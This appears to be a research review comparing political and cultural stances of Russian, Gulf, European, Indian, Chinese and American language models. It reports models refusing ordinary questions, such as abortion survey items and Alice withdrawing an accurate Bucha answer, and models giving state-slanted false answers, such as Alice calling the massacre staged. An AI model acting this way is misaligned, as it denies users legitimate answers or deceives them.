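Samokhodskyi recorded his screen while asking Alice in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Alice wrote an accurate answer that held Russian forces responsible, then replaced it with a refusal seconds later. The model could evidently produce the correct answer, but a filter elsewhere in the product removed it. Tests by Ablove and colleagues showed that some Chinese chatbots also replace answers with refusals.

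Yandex may have trained the model to give the Russian answers or included instructions in its system prompt. A filter that only deletes text can't explain them, because it can't write answers. Alice could also have drawn on web pages found through search. Respublica cites a 2022 study that found Yandex's search engine more likely than Google or Bing to return false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The audit tested only the finished product, so it can't separate these causes.

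Like many Chinese models, Alice may also have shifted from refusing sensitive questions to answering them in official terms. In 2024 officials complained that it would not talk about Bucha and asked for this change. By January 2026 it was telling Russian speakers that the massacre was staged. The evidence is a few anecdotes and a small audit, so the change may be less complete than it looks.

The evidence on GigaChat points more towards a filter. Sber publishes the weights of some versions, so people can test the model without Sber's chatbot around it. In a short forum post, *Iva's Shortform*, Iva describes asking GigaChat 3 a set of 21 questions that are sensitive in Russia, and Alibaba's Qwen3 another 21 that are sensitive in China. GPT-4o answered both sets as a baseline. Claude wrote the questions and analysed the answers.

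| Model and questions | Slanted answers in English (of 21) | Slanted answers in Russian or Chinese (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3, on Russia | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, on Russia | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3, on China | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4o, on China | 4 | 9 |

GigaChat refused only two questions in English and three in Russian. GPT-4o's higher scores on the Chinese set suggest that those questions, or Claude's standards for judging them, made a slant easier to find. But Qwen was far more slanted than GPT-4o on the same questions, while GigaChat was no more slanted than GPT-4o.

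This was a quick, informal check, and Noels and colleagues tested an older version of GigaChat through Sber's service, but the two results are consistent. If GigaChat's weights contain few political restrictions, the canned refusals probably come from a filter that Sber adds outside the model. Someone who downloads GigaChat would then avoid most of the censorship, unlike someone who downloads R1 or Qwen.

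### A Russian exam for models

The Russian Presidential Academy and a computing institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences have developed SLAVA, a test of political knowledge with about 14,000 questions on history, social studies, geography and politics. More than 88% come from open collections of questions for the national school-leaving exam, and experts rated how provocative each question is from 1 to 3. Chetvergov, Sharafetdinov and colleagues (2025) argue in *SLAVA* that existing tests either avoid subjects on which Russia has an established position or use foreign researchers' answers. They hope the benchmark will contribute to "ideological sovereignty".

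Researchers tested 24 models in late 2024. Alibaba's Qwen2 came first overall with 52.4 points out of 100, followed by GigaChat Pro with 48.4 and YandexGPT Pro with 40.9. But GigaChat Pro came first when the researchers averaged scores by subject or by how provocative the questions were. The Russian services' filters may have blocked up to 5% of the questions, which would have lowered their scores.

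The scores partly measure whether a model follows the required answer format. Google's larger Gemma 2 model scored 8.7, below the 11.6 for random answers, while a smaller one scored 34.9. Most questions also have little to do with the model's own stance. One question is who guarantees the Russian constitution (the president), and another is which countries lead in sanctions against Russia. As with China's C-Eval, a high score mainly shows knowledge of the expected answer, so Qwen's first place doesn't mean it shares the Kremlin's views.

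### Russian models with Chinese weights

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, and sanctions limit Russian companies' access to chips, so many of them start from a foreign open-weight model and train it further. A law that the Russian parliament passed in July 2026 calls a model "sovereign" if a Russian company developed and deployed it entirely, and "national" if it uses open-source foreign components.

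According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), Yandex's documentation says the company started training one model from the weights of Qwen2.5-32B and its Alice AI model from those of Qwen3-235B. Yandex said this cut training time about tenfold compared with starting from random weights. Tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe found that models from T-Bank and the phone company MTS are also built on Qwen. Of five major Russian models, only GigaChat was not built on Qwen, although its developers acknowledged taking inspiration from DeepSeek V3.

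Alice's answers about Ukraine therefore probably reflect a Russian political line added to a Chinese model. DeepSeek's two answers in the audit suggest that a Chinese model can pick up some Kremlin language from Russian text alone. Alice gave six such answers out of seven, which suggests that Yandex's later training, search engine or instructions added much more.

A model built on Qwen could also inherit Alibaba's treatment of Chinese politics, but Yandex used the 32B base model, which had not been through Alibaba's final post-training. Haselhorst and colleagues found signs that post-training changed how a smaller Qwen model handles sensitive Chinese topics, so Yandex's model may not have inherited some of Alibaba's restrictions.

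National averages are also harder to interpret when some models are built on foreign ones. As a group, the three Russian models that Buyl and colleagues tested gave relatively high ratings to political figures associated with anti-imperialism, nationalisation, and Russia or the Soviet Union. But one of the three, Vikhr Nemo, is a Russian developer's fine-tuned version of a model from the French company Mistral, so most of its training took place elsewhere.

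### Gulf models

The United Arab Emirates has two main families of models, Falcon and Jais. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre, develops Falcon. The Abu Dhabi company G42 worked with Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the American chipmaker Cerebras to develop Jais, which is designed for Arabic and English. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority created ALLaM, which the state-backed company Humain now uses in its chatbot. The Qatar Computing Research Institute developed Fanar.

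Gulf developers describe cultural alignment in different ways. The Falcon team stresses that its Arabic version was trained on text originally written in Arabic instead of translations. Jais's developers included questions about the Emirates and the region in its post-training. Humain presents its chatbot as rooted in Islamic and Middle Eastern culture, and Fanar has a separate system that looks up Islamic sources before answering religious questions.

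These are the developers' own accounts of their aims and methods, and they don't show how the models answer questions about ruling families, political prisoners, women's rights or Israel. A chatbot could quote the Quran accurately and still avoid all of these subjects.

An independent comparison by Buyl and colleagues covers only Jais and Silma, a small model from the Saudi company SILMA AI. Both were at the extreme conservative-nationalist end of the main axis. They rated human rights advocates low and rated figures tagged as involved in corruption relatively high, whereas the Russian models rated those figures relatively low.

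Silma is built on Google's Gemma, while G42 and its partners trained the tested version of Jais from scratch. Their similar results suggest that Arabic training data or later training mattered more than the base model. Size is a less likely explanation, because Germany's even smaller Teuken scored near the opposite, progressive end. However, the models rated their own descriptions, so the scores also depend on how well a small model judges tone. Because the scores compare average ratings, they can't show what either model would write about the Saudi crown prince or the war in Gaza.

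The ratings also don't show which subjects the models avoid. Noels and colleagues left both models out of their study of refusals, which excluded the smallest models because they often invent facts or fail to recognise people. It is therefore unclear whether Gulf models have restrictions in their weights, as Chinese models do, or rely on filters in the product.

The base of K2 Think, another Emirati model, changed quickly. MBZUAI and G42 released the reasoning model in September 2025. Dataconomy's *MBZUAI unveils K2 Think reasoning model based on Qwen 2.5* (2025) reported that it was built on Alibaba's model, and a discussion on its Hugging Face page gives the base as Qwen2.5-32B, so the first version was a Chinese model with Emirati post-training.

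The second version, from January 2026, has 70 billion parameters and uses the developers' own K2-V2 base, according to MBZUAI (2026), so tests of the first K2 Think may not apply to it. MBZUAI calls the second version "fully sovereign" and open from its pretraining data onwards, which would let outsiders check the claim. Neither version was designed mainly for political conversation. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* says the additional training focused on mathematics, code and science, so any political stance could come largely from the base model.

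### ChatGPT for the Emirates

A government can also ask an American company to adapt its product. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in February that OpenAI and G42 were working on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

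OpenAI officials confirmed that the fine-tuned version was for government use. An unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. It would also speak the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions. Details were still under discussion, so the report is evidence of what the UAE wanted but doesn't show how a finished model answers.

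OpenAI planned to keep offering the global version of ChatGPT in the UAE. Where an answer would include content that Emirati law prohibits, ChatGPT would restrict it and tell the user. Albergotti describes a hypothetical country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might see a message that the request breaks local law.

Users who see that kind of notice at least know something is missing. If the government version were trained to follow a political line, that would be much harder to notice, because the chatbot would just give a different answer. The developer's country would also be a poor guide to the model's stance, since an American company would have trained the model to reflect the Emirati government's outlook.

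## What stances do European and Indian models take?

Tests have not shown that European models share a distinct political outlook. The Swiss institutions behind the Apertus models published the principles they trained into them, while the public knows about the political line planned for the Emirati ChatGPT only through an unnamed source. The large comparisons between countries have left out Indian models.

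### The main European models

Researchers have tested models from the French company Mistral far more often than those from any other European developer. Mistral's models range from Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, to the much newer Mistral Large 4. EuroLLM, from an EU-funded research project, is meant to cover all the EU's official languages. Germany has Teuken, from the publicly funded OpenGPT-X project, and the newer Kolibri-1.

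The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) develop the language model Apertus. They first released it in September 2025 and released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). Apertus 1.5 continues the training of the original, with 2 trillion more word fragments for the larger model and 4 trillion for the smaller, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*. Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026, but Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that weaknesses on key tasks still make it hard for the model to compete.

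Apertus is unusually open for a European model. Its developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights, while Mistral keeps its training data private. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) scored the documentation of 39 models, and the larger Apertus came first with 38 points out of 42. The European models averaged 25.6, below the American average of 28.4.

### How the Apertus charter works

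The technical report *Apertus* (2025) prints the full eleven-article Swiss AI Charter, which the developers based on Swiss constitutional traditions such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. Some articles, such as those on accuracy and preventing harm, would suit almost any chatbot, but others are recognisably Swiss. Under Article 3, the model should avoid taking sides too soon and distinguish between defending fundamental rights and taking partisan positions. Under Article 7, it should prefer consensus to "winner-take-all outcomes", local solutions to central ones, and steady steps to abrupt change.

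Article 7 is not politically neutral, because a model that followed it closely would lean against a plan to centralise a country's schools or to replace its health system all at once. Readers of the charter can at least see that preference and object to it.

The developers wrote the charter themselves, then surveyed 163 Swiss residents about how far chatbots should follow each article. Excluding neutral answers, an average of 97.3% agreed, and the lowest figure was 92.6%, for the article against giving licensed professional advice. This high agreement is unsurprising, since few people would object to principles like respectful communication, and the developers didn't ask anyone to choose between rival charters. When respondents ranked the articles by importance, the one on facts and reasoning came first by a wide margin, and the characteristically Swiss one on collective decisions was among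 the lowest. The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, plans to open the charter to wider participation.

The developers applied the charter mainly during preference training. They first used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to pick out prompts whose answers depend on a person's ideology. Their best classifier matched human labels 73% of the time, though the human labellers agreed unanimously on only 52% of items. Adding prompts from two other collections brought the total to 72,698 controversial prompts. They used another 380,537 prompts for ordinary preference training without the charter.

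Five Llama and Qwen models generated answers to each controversial prompt, sometimes in the role of an assistant that follows the charter. Apertus generated ten more answers per prompt. Qwen3-32B was then given the whole charter, rated every answer from 1 to 9, and compared the five highest-rated answers in pairs.

The training method converts these ratings into ranks. An answer's reward is the share of Apertus's own ten answers that it equals or beats, so an answer that equals or beats eight of them gets 0.8. Training then makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. It pushes the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one towards the reward divided by a constant, minus a correction term. A larger constant keeps the model closer to its earlier version.

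A Chinese model's scores therefore determined what counted as following a Swiss charter. The developers checked this judge by having Qwen make good answers progressively worse and seeing whether the scores fell. This shows that the judge can recognise a bad answer, but not that it interprets "neutrality" as a Swiss citizen would. Casademunt and colleagues found that Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as Tiananmen, so this judge might reward evasive answers about China. More recent slides by Schlag (2026), from the Apertus team, describe using a range of open-weight models as judges, which could reduce the influence of any one model's bias. The slides also confirm that the process uses no direct human feedback.

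The recommended system prompt also summarises the charter and tells the model to emphasise "consensus-building and federalist principles". Someone who runs Apertus without that prompt gets only the effects of its training. The survey measured what Swiss residents think of the principles, not whether the model follows them. Measuring the charter's effect would require asking the model the same political questions before and after the charter training, with and without the system prompt.

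### Foreign policy and world leaders

*The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ülgen, 2025) makes the clearest claim that a model has a European outlook. Ülgen gave ten foreign policy prompts to two American models, two Chinese models and Mistral 7B, and told them to take a firm position. He found that Mistral often departed from the official American position and stressed international rules, which gave its views "a European tint".

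Some of Mistral's answers fit that description. When asked about limiting exports of advanced AI chips to China, ChatGPT cited American national security, while Mistral also mentioned Europe's technological leadership. Mistral was the only model to call NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo compatible with international law, which Ülgen links to a possible French tradition of liberal interventionism. But on trade, Mistral and Meta's Llama both condemned China for benefiting unfairly from globalisation. Mistral also said that the United States should be prepared to use force to protect Taiwan, which is hard to explain as a European stance. The American models, ChatGPT and Llama, both opposed going to war.

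Ten prompts are also too few to show whether a model's answers reflect a consistent worldview or chance. Alali and colleagues tested a version of the same small model and found that its stance changed on 19 of 24 issues when they added arguments or reversed the question. For instance, Mistral and xAI's Grok-3-mini were the only models to favour a role for religion in social life and politics, but both gave the opposite answer to at least one wording. A researcher who asked the French model only once could have reported either stance.

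*Do language models favor their home countries?* used many more answers, including 10,000 from Mistral. The models rated six world leaders from 1 to 5 on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. Mistral didn't rate French president Emmanuel Macron higher than the other models did. Like OpenAI's GPT-4o, Grok and DeepSeek, it rated Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelensky positively and Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin negatively. Mistral and Grok were the least favourable towards the United Nations, which fits poorly with Ülgen's description of a model that supports international rules.

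The Diplomat's *The 3 AI Problem* (2025), which compares Chinese, European and American chatbots, reports that Mistral sits closer to the political centre than some larger Western models, which lean left. The article links this to earlier research in which larger models showed more ideological bias. If size is the reason, the difference has little to do with Europe. Small American models should then also sit closer to the centre, and Mistral's much larger recent models should lean left.

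### German constitutional values

The broadest comparison of European models is MÖVE, a benchmark from Bundesdruckerei, the German government's printing and identity-document company. Dalerci and colleagues ran it in German on 18 American, 16 European and five Chinese models. One part covers eight values from Germany's constitution, including human dignity, freedom, equality and social justice. The models wrote contributions to an imaginary political talk show, giving ten answers to each of five framings of every value.

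A score of 1 means that every answer argued only in favour of the value, and 0 that every answer argued only against it. An answer with arguments on both sides counts as neutral and lowers the score, so a lower score for freedom doesn't show that a model rejects it. The model may, for example, have given arguments for and against letting the state restrict freedom.

Dalerci and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. In the first, a model judge labelled each answer. In the second, they used a smaller program that had learned to recognise stances from German parties' written explanations of their policies. Some of the results were:

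| Model | Developer's region | Model judge | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Europe | 0.960 | 0.904 |
| SauerkrautLM Mixtral | Europe | 0.969 | 0.896 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral | United States | 0.961 | 0.891 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 0.986 | 0.871 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | United States | 0.976 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3 30B | China | 0.978 | 0.606 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 0.964 | 0.588 |

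The classifier gave European models the highest typical scores on most of the values, followed by American and then Chinese models. The judge's scores were almost the same across regions except on freedom, where the median was 0.83 for European models and 0.67 for Chinese ones. Dalerci and colleagues think the pattern may reflect regional differences in training, but call for more research.

The classifier gave Mistral Large 3 the lowest score of all, 0.536, but gave two other Mistral models 0.88. The two Mixtral models in the table count towards different regions because a German company made one and an American company made the other, both by fine-tuning the same French model. Their scores are nearly identical under both methods, so the shared base model may matter more here than the country of the company that fine-tuned it.

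### Is there a European profile?

Tests on China also show no clear difference between European and American models. In the Vals AI ranking, Mistral Large 4 and Kolibri-1 came 15th and 20th of 25, and American models ranked both above and below each of them. On Aleph Alpha's questions about sensitive Chinese subjects, Mistral Small gave balanced answers more often than Claude, but this compares only two companies.

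Much of the other evidence concerns knowledge or language skill. MÖVE also asked models how 64 German parties had answered policy questions in four federal elections. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini tied for first with 67.1% correct, and the best European model, Mistral Small 3.1, scored 64.5%. The median for small European models was 31.2%, slightly worse than guessing among three options. In another part of the benchmark, the smallest EuroLLM was asked for summaries in German but wrote fewer than half of them in that language.

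The Apertus developers' own quiz about Switzerland gave a similar result. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B answered 72.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 60.2% for the larger Apertus model and 62.1% for the smaller one. Like C-Eval and SLAVA, the quiz measures knowledge rather than stance.

None of these tests has shown a distinct European profile. They rely heavily on one company, often on its oldest small model, and their results conflict on what the profile would be. A better test would compare several current European models with American and Chinese models of similar size, in several languages and with many wordings of each question. It would also need questions on which European and American public opinion clearly differ, such as gun ownership, the death penalty and public health insurance. If the European models' answers were then more similar to one another than to the other models'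 answers, their origin would be a plausible explanation.

### Indian models

India's best-known developers are Sarvam, BharatGen and Krutrim. Sarvam is a start-up in Bengaluru that the government chose in 2025 to build a national model with subsidised computing power. BharatGen is a publicly funded group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Krutrim belongs to the business group of Bhavish Aggarwal, who co-founded the ride-hailing company Ola.

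All three present their models as better suited to India's languages, and their published results mostly concern translation, speech, mathematics and exam questions, not politics. Some of the models are also built on foreign ones. Sarvam made its 2025 model Sarvam-M by further training the French model Mistral Small, so a slant in Sarvam-M could have come from France, India or both.

Neither the large comparisons by Buyl and colleagues, Ozerov, and Dalerci and colleagues nor the tests on Kashmir include an Indian model.

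### Gemini and the prime minister

The best-known dispute about a chatbot's politics in India involved an American product. In February 2024 a user posted screenshots of himself asking Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that Modi had been accused of implementing policies that some experts called fascist, and mentioned his party's Hindu nationalism, its treatment of dissent, and violence against religious minorities. When the user asked the same question about Donald Trump, Gemini told him to try a Google search.

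Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, said that Gemini's answer violated India's rules for online platforms and parts of its criminal code. Google said that it had acted quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on politics and current events. Chandrasekhar replied that being unreliable didn't exempt a platform from the law.

The technology ministry introduced its permission requirement a week after this exchange. Start-ups protested, and Chandrasekhar said it was aimed at large platforms. By the time the ministry dropped it, Google had begun to block Gemini's answers to many questions about India's coming general election, and it planned to do the same in other countries with elections that year. Neither the advisory nor its replacement settled whether Gemini's answer had broken the law.

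The contrast with the answer about Trump was the stronger part of the complaint, because it suggested that Gemini applied different rules to different leaders. Testing that would require asking identically worded questions about many leaders, repeatedly and in several languages.

The same design would work for Indian models. Researchers could ask models from Sarvam, BharatGen and Krutrim about Modi and the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, the 2002 Gujarat riots, and the 2019 law that eased citizenship for non-Muslim migrants. They could ask in English, Hindi and Tamil, test foreign models for comparison, and count refusals separately from slanted answers.

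Testing a model's views on caste takes more than one kind of question. A common method is to give the model a sentence with a gap, for instance about who cleans the sewers, and count how often it chooses "Dalit", the name for castes once treated as untouchable, over "Brahmin", the traditional priestly caste. This tests whether the model has learned a stereotype, but not whether it would defend or oppose reserving university places and government jobs for lower castes, which is the question Indian parties argue about.

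## Do Chinese and American models differ in moral and cultural values?

Researchers have surveyed Chinese and American models on moral and cultural values and found little difference on questions of personal morality, so a model that defends Beijing's record in Xinjiang might still hold liberal views on divorce. In the largest comparison, models from both countries resembled Americans more than Chinese people. Two smaller studies found national differences, but their evidence is weaker.

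### Twenty models and two surveys

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. The Chinese models included DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, and the American ones included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first survey was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, in which people rate from 1 to 5 how well each of 36 statements describes them. One statement is "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". The statements measure six concerns: care (avoiding harm to others), equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The second survey consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey. They ask how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

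The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people on the first survey, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans on the second. They asked the questions in both English and Chinese, and either told the model it was Chinese, told it it was American, or didn't mention nationality. Each model took each survey 20 times for every combination of language and nationality instruction, and the researchers averaged its ratings for each question.

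### Measuring similarity

People use rating scales differently. Some give high ratings to almost everything, which says little about what matters most to them. Haslett and colleagues therefore standardised the ratings by subtracting each respondent's own average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out that respondent's ratings are. Here is an invented example with three statements:

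| Respondent | Care | Loyalty | Authority | Standardised ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American person | 5 | 3 | 1 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Chinese person | 3 | 5 | 4 | −1.22, +1.22, 0 |
| Model | 5 | 4 | 3 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |

The next step is to calculate the cosine similarity, which treats each list of ratings as an arrow and measures the angle between them. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Calculating it means multiplying the two respondents' ratings for each statement, adding up the products, and dividing by the two arrows' lengths multiplied together, which is always 3 with three standardised ratings.

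For the model and the American, the products are 1.5, 0 and 1.5, so the similarity is 3 / 3 = 1. The model's ratings are less extreme than the American's but follow the same pattern. For the model and the Chinese person, the products are −1.5, 0 and 0, so the similarity is −1.5 / 3 = −0.5. Without standardising, the two similarities would have been 0.96 and 0.94, almost hiding the difference in priorities.

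### Results

On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was on average 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. This gap was only slightly smaller for the Chinese models (roughly 0.29) than for the American ones (roughly 0.32). On the moral foundations questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, and the developer's country made no detectable difference.

Judging from the published coefficients, asking in Chinese instead of English narrowed the World Values Survey gap by about 0.08. Telling a model that it was Chinese had an effect of similar size. Both had a larger effect than the developer's country, but the models still resembled Americans more than Chinese people.

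The moral foundations questionnaire is weaker evidence than the World Values Survey questions, because it hardly separates the two populations, while the survey questions separate them as expected. On the questionnaire, the average Chinese ratings were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so a model that answered exactly like the average Chinese respondent would have looked slightly American. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found a much larger skew toward Americans in all 20 models than in the Chinese average.

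The main World Values Survey result covers only 15 models because Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Baidu's Ernie 4.5 refused some questions in all 20 attempts, including whether abortion is justifiable. Leaving them out probably didn't create the skew, since the five came from both countries. When the researchers gave the models a nationality, only three had to be left out, and the same questions again accounted for the skew.

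### Which questions make the models look American?

To find out, the researchers removed each moral concern or survey question in turn and recalculated the similarities. On the moral foundations questionnaire, only removing care narrowed the gap, by about a third. Americans and models rated the care statements higher than any others, while Chinese people gave them average ratings. Removing authority or loyalty widened the gap.

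The most influential World Values Survey questions were about homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming government benefits illegally. Chinese people found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans and models did, and corporal punishment and false benefit claims more justifiable. Removing any one of these questions narrowed the gap by no more than a tenth, so the result doesn't depend on a single topic. The developer's country significantly changed the gap only on the homosexuality question, where Chinese models were slightly more accepting than American ones.

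These answers could be liberal without being especially American. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that the United States is unusual on the World Values Survey's map of cultures because Americans are more religious and nationalist than people in other industrial democracies. Haslett and colleagues compared models only with Americans and Chinese people, so their study would have counted a model with Swedish or Australian values as American if it came out closer to Americans than to Chinese people.

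Haslett and colleagues conclude that Chinese models tend to reinforce American values despite Beijing's demand for socialist ones. Their 19 questions support a narrower conclusion. The World Values Survey also asks about political systems and security, but it lacks Chinese answers to some of those questions, so the researchers left them out. China's official list of core socialist values doesn't mention divorce, casual sex or corporal punishment, and a Chinese developer can meet the state's demands on Taiwan and Tiananmen without changing its model's answers on those three subjects.

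Companies keep most of their training data secret, so the researchers could only suggest causes. About half of the text on the web is in English, and Chinese developers may have trained models on the outputs of American ones. Developers in both countries also train their models to be harmless, which is close to what the care statements measure. This training would explain the skew on care better than the skew on casual sex.

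### Studies that found a national difference

An earlier study, *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), reached a different conclusion, describing the Chinese models it tested as collectivist and the American ones as individualist. The researchers gave 472 moral choices, all in Chinese, to two Chinese models (ChatGLM2 and Baidu's Ernie) and two American ones (GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro). Each option represented one or two principles, so the researchers could infer each model's ranking of the principles from its choices. Ernie ranked public safety and social order highly, while the American models ranked respect for individual wishes highly.

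Thirty Chinese university students also responded to the scenarios. The American models matched the students' choices best, but ChatGLM came closest to their ranking of principles. One reason may be that the ranking left out choices a model was unsure about, and ChatGLM gave its lowest confidence score to 43% of its choices. With only 30 students and no American respondents, the study can't show which population a model resembles.

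The Chinese models were also less confident, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues link to a Chinese preference for moderation. A simpler explanation is that the Chinese models were weaker. When the researchers asked whether something was moral and then reversed the question, ChatGLM and Ernie gave consistent answers just over half the time, compared with 84% for GPT-3.5. All four models are now obsolete. Another test of older models, reprinted in *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025), found that both countries' models put the community before the individual.

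A newer study, *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026), concludes that models do reflect the countries that developed them. It uses six scales that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede devised to compare national cultures. They include power distance (how far people accept unequal power) and indulgence (how freely a society lets people enjoy life).

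The researchers asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from the debating website Kialo. Each statement counted towards one or more of Hofstede's scales. The American models generally agreed that "Unpaid internships should be banned", which counted as low power distance, while the Chinese models tended to disagree.

The Chinese and American models differed in the same direction as Chinese and American people on all six scales. But the comparison used only statements on which the two groups of models had disagreed, then stretched the scores to fit a scale from 0 to 100. These choices make the differences look much larger than they are, although they don't by themselves explain why the models differ in the same direction as people.

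The scores for all the statements give a different impression. These are the averages on a scale from −2 to +2, with the American models answering in English and the Chinese ones in Chinese:

| Scale | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen 2.5 | Chinese people compared with Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 | Higher |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 | Lower |
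| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 | Lower |

Qwen resembled Chinese people on all six scales. DeepSeek had low power distance, like Llama, and was the most indulgent of the four models. GPT-4.1's power distance was closer to Qwen's than to Llama's. The Chinese and American models' averages differed by at most 0.23 on any scale. On five of the scales, the gap between the two models from each country was larger than the gap between the country averages. With two models per country, these results are better evidence of differences between companies than between countries.

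Negru and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may have had international users in mind, or that the two models capture different sides of Chinese culture. The second explanation could fit any pair of models, so it is hard to test.

The scoring has problems too. The same four models decided which scale each statement belonged to and what agreeing with it indicated. Four people checked a sample and confirmed about 95% of these assignments, but they came from the United States and Europe, and no Chinese speaker checked the machine-translated statements. Some assignments are also doubtful. For example, agreeing that Britain should stay in the European Union rather than accept a hard Brexit counted as a dislike of uncertainty, but it might just be an opinion about Brexit.

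### Newer evidence

Several studies from 2026 bear on the question, but none repeats the comparison of both countries' models with both countries' people.

In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six models, including DeepSeek, to rate the acceptability of actions in institutional scenarios, such as bribery, tax evasion and whistleblowing, and in purely personal ones, such as deceiving a friend. In Mandarin, DeepSeek rated the actions in the institutional scenarios as less acceptable than four American models did. When a DeepSeek rating is paired at random with one from the American models, DeepSeek's is lower about 16 percentage points more often than it is higher. Ratings for the personal scenarios did not differ significantly.

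Powdthavee attributes the difference to Chinese restrictions on content about corruption and government. That would fit a pattern in which Chinese models differ on politics but not on private morality. However, the evidence comes from only one Chinese model, and the analysis was exploratory. A developer would get the same result by training its model to be stricter in Chinese about breaking rules.

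*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, by contrast, does compare models with local people.

A 2026 audit found no clear sign that DeepSeek R1, the only Chinese model it included, matched Chinese people's moral judgements better than GPT-4o did. The audit tested whether a model's judgements of moral dilemmas changed from case to case in the same way as those of people in a given country, including China and the United States. In Chinese, R1's judgements at least roughly followed Chinese people's in 8 of 36 sets of conditions, and GPT-4o's did in 7. R1's judgements ran in the opposite direction in 14 sets, compared with 9 for GPT-4o.

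*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models. It tested six Chinese and four American models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, on scenarios in which two values conflict, such as a country planning a dam that would damage its neighbours' environment. It також gives full rankings of ten values for two slightly older models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Both had security, benevolence (caring for people one knows) and universalism (caring for all people and nature) as their top three, and power and pleasure last. The American model ranked conformity fifth and the Chinese one ranked it seventh, contrary to the usual stereotype.

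This similarity fits Haslett and colleagues' finding, but the study had no human respondents to compare the models with and did not analyse the results by country.

### How reliable are survey answers?

The main objection to this work is that a model's survey answers may depend more on the survey than on the model. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five American and French models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

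They also tested an earlier claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. GPT-4o showed preferences when it had to choose between countries, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time. The models that Negru and colleagues tested also had to agree or disagree with each statement, so forced choices may account for some of the differences between those models.

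Haslett and colleagues used only one wording and one answer format, which could have affected their results too. But random errors from the format should make a model less similar to both populations, and wouldn't consistently favour Americans. The large skew towards Americans is therefore more believable than the 0.03 difference between the two countries' models, which another format might remove or enlarge.

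A bias that all the models share would be more serious. Respondents to the moral foundations questionnaire rate how well statements describe them, and a chatbot trained to be kind will probably say that it cares about suffering. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that answers to an earlier version of the questionnaire changed with the language, and it does not treat those answers as direct evidence of a model's moral outlook.

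Zhang and colleagues found that models' priorities also change when they have to make a decision. All ten models gave more weight to benevolence and tradition in concrete conflicts than on a standard questionnaire, and nine gave less to conformity. The shifts were similar for Chinese and American models. So a questionnaire may misjudge what models would advise in practice, but to a similar degree for both countries. However, another language model scored the answers, which could account for some of the shared pattern.

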